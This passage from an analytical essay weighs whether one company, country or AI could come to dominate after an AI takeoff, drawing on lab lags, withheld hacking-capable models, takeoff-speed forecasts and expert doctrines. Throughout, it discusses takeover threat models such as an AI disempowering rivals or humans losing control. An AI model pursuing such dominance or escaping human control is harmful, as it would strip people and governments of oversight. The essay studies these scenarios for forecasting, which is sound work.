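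The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI found that *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* on average since 2023. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, on 12.

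Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took Kimi K3 as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said only ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous hacking abilities, and the tests Kimi K3 did well on mostly measured other things. In October, Epoch AI's measurement of hacking ability put the best open-weight model, which is also Chinese, six to seven months behind, at the low end of Amodei's range.

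### What companies hold back

Public comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before others had a model as good at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks.

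In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, after Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models was therefore about four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals overlap.

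Experts disagreed for weeks about whether this lead existed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested a specialised version of GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion over how the standard GPT-5.5 compared. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the tests were too easy to separate the stronger version from its rivals. Specialists could easily miss a lead of several months in a secret model if they can miss one in a model that has been announced.

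The lead was also limited in scope. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's lead much less clear in discovering flaws than in exploiting known ones. Organisations that used it recorded a far higher number of serious flaws than usual, but they were also searching harder, with up to $100 million in free usage from Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily audited program, used the model and found one minor flaw and four false alarms. Still, if Sotala was right that one weapon may be enough, a lead in a single dangerous skill could matter more than a lead on a general index.

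In September, OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If both companies hold back about the same amount, comparing their released models still gives roughly the right gap. The comparison understates the leader's position only if the leader holds back more than its rivals.

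How much companies usually hold back is uncertain. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, written in August 2025, judges that their internal models were sometimes several months ahead of public ones in particular abilities, but not six months ahead in general. Its example is an internal OpenAI model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad well before any public OpenAI model was likely to match it. That was eight months before Mythos Preview, and companies then had less reason to hold a model back. Anthropic has since shown that a company can sell some models while restricting its best one, which weakens Christiano's case for several competing actors.

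### Two discoveries in cryptography

The clearest recent sign of a short lag between two leaders comes from tests of unreleased models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing these models. Such weaknesses are hard to find, so if two companies found them within months of each other, probably neither was far ahead.

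We can't say how short the lag was, because the companies are withholding the exact dates and did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. One company may have made its discovery in the summer and the other in November, or one discovery may have been deeper. The discoveries were also not entirely independent evidence about AI progress, since we would expect two companies with similar methods and computers to reach similar abilities at around the same time. A rival with far less computing power might be much further behind.

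Both companies are American, and both promptly reported their findings to the US government. This is evidence of two near-equals if the actors are companies, but if they are countries, one government learned about a powerful ability before its main rivals, as far as anyone has said publicly. The two companies warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They also supported the government's public call to move quickly to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. A government that wanted to use the discovery to dominate others would have had good reason to keep quiet, since the warning gives every other country time to protect itself.

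### Forecasters who revised their views

The clearest written revision is to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the fictional company OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts in early 2026, reports that the race looked closer than predicted, with a lead of zero to two months between the top American companies. It also estimates that AI was improving at about 65 percent of the speed in the scenario.

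Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had objected to the large lead as soon as the scenario appeared. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he called it "very wrong" to treat rivals as three or more months behind. He expected what he called slipstream effects to keep the companies close, because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He noted that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner and no longer was.

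Someone involved in the AI Futures Project's war games replied that over the previous six months they too had come to see the race as closer, and so had moved away from this part of *AI 2027*. But they still thought one company might lead by a couple of months in a few years, because an unusually small gap tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This fits Bostrom's point that even among equally good projects, chance alone usually puts one some way ahead. However, the ordinary gap may itself be very small if staff and ideas move between companies as freely as Harms thinks.

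None of them said that the closer race had changed their probability of a single winner. In their later variant, three American companies are within a month of each other, yet the scenario still ends with one AI enforcing a treaty. They may therefore think the size of the lead has more effect on who wins than on how many win.

Sacks drew a much bigger conclusion in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval. He wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. He thought overtaking should be impossible if one company had achieved a rapid takeoff.

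Sacks is right that no company had a runaway lead by August 2025, but that doesn't rule out a later one. People who forecast a rapid takeoff mostly expected it to begin once AI could do AI research. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* responds to claims by Sacks and another White House official that recent progress had discredited forecasts of imminent AGI. It compares the officials to someone who heard a warning about Covid in November 2019 and called it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody they knew was ill. The comparison is logically fair, though each year without a runaway leader is slight evidence against forecasts of one by then. Sacks himself added that the race was "highly dynamic" and that the situation could change.

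By July 2026 Sacks' concern had shifted to China. After Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking of models that build websites, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He used this to argue for lighter regulation of American companies, so his reading of the evidence also supported a policy he already favoured.

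The spread of frontier AI has also contradicted a forecaster who expected concentration. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's essays, identifies his expectation that open models would fade as the clearest miss. This matters for his geopolitical argument, in which a country gains by keeping its best AI to itself. The reviewer leaves his forecasts of an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage ungraded because their dates have not arrived. No stated reasons link the fall in Metaculus's singleton forecast to the spread of frontier AI.

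### Anthropic's forecast of a longer lead

Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. In an essay published shortly after R1 appeared, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he argued that enforcement of American chip export limits would determine whether the world became unipolar or bipolar. He thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, but he was not sure that a unipolar world would last.

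Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. Anthropic says this lead depends on three policies: tighter controls on chips, measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models (distillation), and faster adoption of AI in democracies. In the paper's scenario without these policies, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

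Anthropic stands to benefit from these policies. Its Chinese competitors would lose access to chips and American models, and it would gain customers if the US government promoted American AI abroad. This is a reason to examine the evidence for its forecast closely, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

The evidence that China trails in chip production is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It is less clear how much a chip shortage slows a follower down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models that trail the frontier by months. Anthropic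 would answer that such companies keep up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation. If so, closing these routes would lengthen the lag, but nobody has closed them yet.

Anthropic's forecast is about a group of countries, not one company. In its favourable scenario, several American companies share the frontier. Anthropic also rejects the idea that there is a point after which one side has won for good. It gives no probability for either scenario and does not condition them on takeoff speed.

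Takeoff speed determines how much a lead of that size would be worth. In the AI Futures Project's review, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about a year, and his co-author Eli Lifland's is about two. The table shows where a runner-up would be when the leader reached superintelligence, if both took equally long.

| Runner-up's lag | One-year takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
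|---|---|---|
| 1 month (middle of the AI Futures Project's range for American companies) | 11 months in | 23 months in |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag since 2023) | 5 months in | 17 months in |
| 18 months (middle of Anthropic's range for 2028) | 6 months from starting | 6 months in |

With a lag of 18 months and a one-year takeoff, the United States would have superintelligence before China had automated its coding, and Bostrom expected one winner in that situation. With the present lag, China would be well into its own takeoff by then. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar argument that Chinese developers could probably follow an American superintelligence closely, so the United States would lose its monopoly, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, unless its advantage was immediately decisive. In the middle row of the table, the advantage would have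 to be decisive within seven months.

### Would followers keep up once AI does the research?

Sacks and Harms both reason from a period when people still did most of the work of improving AI. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which the median member of Anthropic's technical staff thought AI doubled their coding speed. The project expected a much smaller effect on research as a whole, because experiments also need computing power. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still places full automation of coding in the future, and defines it as the point when the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

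The record since 2023 is therefore good evidence about how far followers would lag behind the leader at the start of a takeoff. Whether that lag then grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how followers have been keeping up, because automation would affect each of their methods differently.

| How followers keep up now | When AI does most of the research |
|---|---|
| Training on answers from the leader's models | Impossible if the leader lets nobody else use its best model |
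| Hiring the leader's staff | Less useful if AIs make most of the discoveries and few people understand them |
| Reading published research | Less useful if the leader stops publishing |
| Buying or smuggling chips | Still useful, but slow compared with a takeoff of months |
| Stealing a model | More useful, since the stolen model can do research for the thief |

Most of these changes favour the leader, but theft helps followers and could outweigh the others. A follower that stays the same amount of time behind can still fall further behind in ideas, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model.

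How far the record should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose two people in 2023 each gave a single winner a 50 percent chance. Both thought that if power was going to stay divided, there was a 90 percent chance of short lags between developers in the years before AI automated research. The first expected a winner to emerge only during takeoff, so she thought short lags were 80 percent likely even if one actor would eventually dominate. Given the short lags observed since then, her estimate falls from 50 to 47 percent by Bayes' theorem. The second thought an eventual winner would probably be well ahead already, so he gave short lags only a 40 percent chance in that case. His estimate falls to 31 percent.

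## Comparing the estimates: how much depends on takeoff speed

Forecasters have answered many different questions about dominance, so few of their answers are directly comparable. In the table, rows marked "by speed" contain judgments about a stated takeoff speed, rows marked "overall" concern roughly the same event at any speed, and rows marked "alone" have no close match.

| Source and date | Event | Assumed takeoff speed | Estimate | Comparable |
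|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | The first project finishes takeoff before any other starts | Fast: minutes to days | Almost certain | By speed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The same | Moderate: months to years | Could easily go either way | By speed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The same | Slow: decades or longer | Very unlikely | By speed |
| Christiano, 2018 | The builder of AGI has a decisive strategic advantage | Fast by his doubling test | Yes | By speed |
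| Christiano, 2018 | The same | Slow by his doubling test | No, because rivals are nearly equal | By speed |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | One project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage | One to ten years | At least 30 percent, from an argument he later corrected | By speed |
| Bostrom, 2005 | Life from Earth eventually forms a singleton | None | More likely than not | Overall |
| Online poll, 2020 | One AGI or AGI project gains a decisive strategic advantage | None | About 62 percent | Overall |
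| Metaculus, November 2025 | Transformative AI results in a singleton | None | 33 percent | Overall |
| Manifold, 2025 | One superintelligence outgrows every government | None | 64 percent | Overall |
| Anthis, 2026 | The same | None | 75 percent | Overall |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, 2023 | One AGI disempowers its rivals | Any, since takeoff time cancels out | Fairly likely | Alone |
| Hanson, 2023 | One AI suddenly rises and takes over | A fast rise is part of the event | Much less than 1 percent | Alone |
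| *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, 2025 or later | One project dominates without an existential catastrophe | None | About 17 percent | Alone |
| Metaculus, 2024 to 2025 | One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI | None | 3 to 7 percent | Alone |
| Brandt and Segal, 2026 | Few actors, rather than dozens, can build frontier AI in 2035 | None | 46 percent of respondents | Alone |

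Bostrom and Christiano each judged more than one takeoff speed, and both thought a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely. But they measured speed differently, so Kokotajlo's 30 percent fits Bostrom's view of a moderate takeoff and conflicts with Christiano's view of a slow one. None of these forecasters gave probabilities for two different speeds, so we can't tell from their estimates how steeply the probability rises with speed.

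The overall numerical estimates range from 33 to 75 percent, partly because the poll was about an ability, the Metaculus question is about an outcome, and the Manifold question only requires an AI to outgrow governments one at a time. The company forecast has hardly changed. It was 5 percent in June 2026, with 78 forecasters, as shown in the related questions for Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

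### From the chance of each speed to an overall chance

To get an overall probability, a forecaster multiplies the chance of each takeoff speed by the chance of dominance at that speed, and adds the results:

P(dominance) = P(fast) × P(dominance if fast) + P(moderate) × P(dominance if moderate) + P(slow) × P(dominance if slow)

Here are three invented forecasters. All figures are percentages, in the order fast, moderate, slow.

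| Forecaster | Chance of each speed | Chance of dominance at each speed | Sum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 30 | 80, 40, 15 | 24 + 16 + 4.5 | About 45 |
| B | 30, 40, 30 | 40, 30, 20 | 12 + 12 + 6 | 30 |
| C | 10, 30, 60 | 80, 40, 15 | 8 + 12 + 9 | 29 |

B and C give almost the same overall estimate. B thinks takeoff speed makes a modest difference, while C thinks it makes an enormous difference but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. If they learned that takeoff was going to be fast, B would move to 40 percent and C to 80 percent. Readers therefore can't tell from an overall estimate alone, such as the 33 percent on Metaculus, how much the forecasters think speed matters.

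A and C agree on how likely dominance is at each takeoff speed. Their overall estimates still differ by about 16 points, entirely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, can measure how much speed matters to each of them. If A's probabilities are right, her expected score is 0.247 when she doesn't know the speed and 0.182 when she does. C's expected score improves from 0.206 to 0.165, and B's only from 0.210 to 0.204. Learning the speed would therefore remove only about a quarter of A's uncertainty, even though she thinks dominance is more than five times as likely after a fast takeoff as after a slow one.

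### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Several people have published forecasts that could supply the chance of each speed. They start and stop the clock at different points.

| Forecaster | Clock starts | Clock stops | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | 25 percent under 1 year, 50 percent under 4, 75 percent under 10 |
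| Scott Alexander, 2026 | The same | AI with its own laboratories and factories could achieve a century of technological progress in a year | 25 percent under 2 years, 50 percent under 10, 75 percent under 50 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | 25 percent under 8.45 months, 50 percent under 28.1, 75 percent under 117 |
| Eli Lifland, 2025 to 2026 | AI can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30 percent under 1 year, 50 percent under 2, 80 percent under about 10 |

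Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, gives his numbers in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to shorten takeoff, but calls its speed one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He allows for a long gap before the second finish line mainly because people usually have to work with one generation of technology before they can invent the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, nobody can fit a century of progress into one year, however intelligent the AI is. But he also points out that people now discover more in a year than they did in the century after 4100 BC.

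He also gives even odds that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. His median for reaching genius level is four years. So in most of the futures he imagines, someone has superhuman AI while much of the economy is still adjusting to ordinary AI. The leader's rivals would not yet have made full use of the AI they already had.

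The Metaculus forecast of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence has shortened steadily. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), the median user forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024, 32.6 in October 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026. According to The Decoder, weak AGI here means a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics section of a university entrance test from a picture. It must also explore every room of a difficult video game.

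Lifland and Kokotajlo base their forecasts on a model of AI research, which they adjust using their own judgement. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland raised the model's probability of a takeoff in under one year from 26 to 30 percent, and in under three years from 43 to 60 percent. He did so mostly because the model omits robots, chip factories and the rest of the economy, which AI could also automate. He gave the two-year median and the ten-year figure in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

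In this model, a very fast takeoff depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. An AI with twice the taste gets twice as much out of the same computers. Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^*M*, and the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress then accelerates without extra computing power if and only if *M* is greater than β. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, it did in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of research speed took 20 percent longer than the one before.

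That difference matters more for dominance than the length of takeoff does. Suppose a leader takes six months to double its research speed for the first time, and a runner-up follows the same path six months behind. When the runner-up starts, the leader is twice as fast. A year later, the leader is about 15 times as fast as the runner-up if each doubling takes 70 percent as long as the previous one, but only 1.7 times as fast if each doubling takes 20 percent longer. Real takeoffs would be faster in both cases, since developers would also be adding computers.

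In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team later revised its forecasting model to include the time a developer needs to retrain an AI model after finding a better method, which makes very short takeoffs less likely. One of the team's forecasters also suspected that the forecasting model omits other delays of this kind, so he gave a 25 percent chance that they would prevent a takeoff shorter than six months.

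These sources are not fully independent. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's slower numbers over Kokotajlo's.

### What the speed forecasts imply

To compare the forecasts, we can sort takeoffs into those lasting less than a year, one to ten years, and more than ten years. Lifland's forecast gives these probabilities of roughly 30, 50 and 20 percent. Alexander's first finish line gives 25, 50 and 25 percent, and Metaculus is close to that. A's chances of dominance at each speed then imply an overall probability of 47 percent with Lifland's forecast and 44 percent with either of the others. Using Alexander's second, more demanding finish line lowers it to between 28 and 38 percent, a larger change than switching forecasters makes.

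These bands differ from Bostrom's. He defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts days at most, and few people expect one that fast. In November 2024, users answering the question from casens gave about a 2 percent chance to a gap of less than a day and 11 percent to one of more than 50 years. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff of days a 3 percent chance and a moderate one 70 percent. Raising her probability of dominance in the fast case from 50 to 100 percent would add 1.5 points to her overall probability, while the same change in the moderate case would add 35. Bostrom was most confident about the fast case, but it has very little effect on an overall estimate today. That estimate depends mostly on the moderate case, which he thought could go either way.

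The speed forecasts also leave out deliberate delays. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if developers went as fast as technically feasible, and Alexander assumes no nuclear war and no international pause. Yet he gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. If A accepted that figure and thought a pause would make any takeoff slow, her chances of a fast, moderate and slow takeoff would become 18, 24 and 58 percent, and her overall estimate would fall from 45 to 33 percent. Metaculus users are less hopeful, at least in the short run. In June 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that the two countries would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030.

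### Speed as a stand-in for other causes

A forecaster can give very different probabilities for fast and slow takeoffs without thinking that speed itself affects the outcome. For example, she might think that only the leader's head start matters, and give a single winner a 90 percent chance if it is long and 10 percent if it is short, whatever the speed. But she also thinks fast takeoffs usually follow a secret breakthrough, so 90 percent of them come with a long head start, compared with 10 percent of slow ones. Her probability of dominance is then 82 percent for a fast takeoff and 18 percent for a slow one. From these two estimates, she seems to believe in the effect of speed about as strongly as A does, but she would expect slowing AI down to reduce the chance of dominance only if it also shortened the leader's head start.

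We can separate the effect of speed from the factors that tend to accompany it by holding the length of takeoff fixed and varying one factor at a time.

**The starting lag** between the leader and its rivals can decide the outcome if takeoff lasts a year. It matters much less if takeoff lasts a week, because even a month's lead is then enough to win, or if it lasts thirty years, unless the leader pulls away. Lags also have causes unrelated to takeoff speed. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI led early on mostly because it started using large amounts of computing power before its competitors. He thought his team could have predicted today's closer race if it had guessed that computing power would not be very concentrated. He thinks a close race makes concentrated power "at least a bit less likely".

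**Secrecy** works mainly by preserving the lag, since the leader keeps its lead if nobody can steal or copy its model. If a rival with enough computers steals the model at the start of a one-year takeoff, the lead disappears. Secrecy can therefore be decisive at the takeoff speeds where the lag is decisive. The lag also affects secrecy. Lifland expects a closer race to narrow the gap between the models that companies use internally and the ones they release, presumably because a company that holds back would lose customers.

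**The balance of attack and defence** is the only one of these factors that could determine the outcome at every takeoff speed. If nuclear weapons would survive any attack and deter it, as Fearon argued, several powers remain even after a one-day takeoff. If defences take at least as long as attacks, a leader with an hour's head start wins in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because the length of takeoff cancels out.

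If attackers have an advantage over defenders, a singleton could also form without any one actor winning. Lifland thinks that once many people have superintelligence, someone might be able to build a weapon that destroys everything and that nobody can defend against. He therefore expects considerably more global governance than exists now, even with many AIs. If that governance could overrule every government and AI, the outcome would be unipolar, however slowly it arrived.

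**State intervention** can decide which company wins even if there is no lag between competitors. Lifland pointed out that if the government favoured one company and used that company's AIs all the time, the company could probably crush competitors with nearly equal technology. This might not leave one actor in the world, because foreign governments may do the same for their own companies. Officials can choose a favourite during a takeoff that lasts a year, but they must choose beforehand if it lasts only days.

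Speed may also matter in its own right. Lifland suggested that in a fast takeoff, one actor or a small group may at some point be able to decide what happens from then on. Many AIs might exist later, but the place of each would depend on that decision. A slower takeoff would give other people time to influence it. His list of possible deciders includes the American and Chinese governments together, so his argument is stronger support for a small group deciding than for only one actor doing so.

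When Daniel Filan interviewed Lifland, he described an earlier guest's argument that AIs with different goals would respect one another's property rights. That guest, Guive Assadi, reasoned that each AI would expect better AIs to come later, so an AI that robbed weaker ones would set a dangerous precedent for itself. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so at some point an AI would no longer need to fear a successor. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time. If it does, the incentive to respect others could last through a long takeoff, but in a very short one the leading AI might soon have nothing to fear.

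Takeoff speed seems to matter most through its effect on the other factors. It determines whether a six-month lead is trivial or overwhelming, and whether a government or a thief can act in time. But speed can't make up for an attack that doesn't work. And for takeoffs of a year or two, which are quite likely according to many current forecasts, a forecaster would learn rather little from knowing the speed but not the lag.

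### Three doctrines

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, sorts experts' public statements by what they predict.

| Doctrine | Expected pace | Expected outcome | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence within years, through automated AI research | The first actor to build it controls it and can overpower everyone else | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
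| Extinction | Much the same | Humans lose control and die out or lose power permanently | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Replacement | Usually slower | AI takes over much human work, but states and the economy survive | Yann LeCun, an AI researcher |

People who hold the first two doctrines largely agree about speed but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. The extinction doctrine doesn't specify how many AIs would end up in control, since it covers both a sudden takeover by one AI and a gradual transfer of decisions to many. The paper's list of extinction estimates includes Christiano at 50 percent, although he has long expected several competing actors by default.

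Most supporters of the replacement doctrine expect slower progress, which fits the idea that speed decides the outcome. But the paper places essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under this doctrine, and both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. In those essays, AI does most jobs and speeds up science without overturning the political order. The paper also cites Amodei's writing on chip exports, which treats a lasting lead as possible, as a source for the dominance doctrine. Someone who expects rapid progress can evidently describe either outcome, depending on the question he is answering.

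Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts don't fit neatly into one group. They chose which statements to discuss rather than surveying a sample of experts, so their paper can't show how common each view is. Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but that is no reason to doubt where they placed the clearest cases.

The doctrines also combine a view about speed with a view about the outcome, so some forecasters don't fit any of them. In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted a takeoff lasting years but still thought one project could come to dominate. Hanson expects machines to transform the economy and eventually conquer the Earth, but with power spread among many of them.
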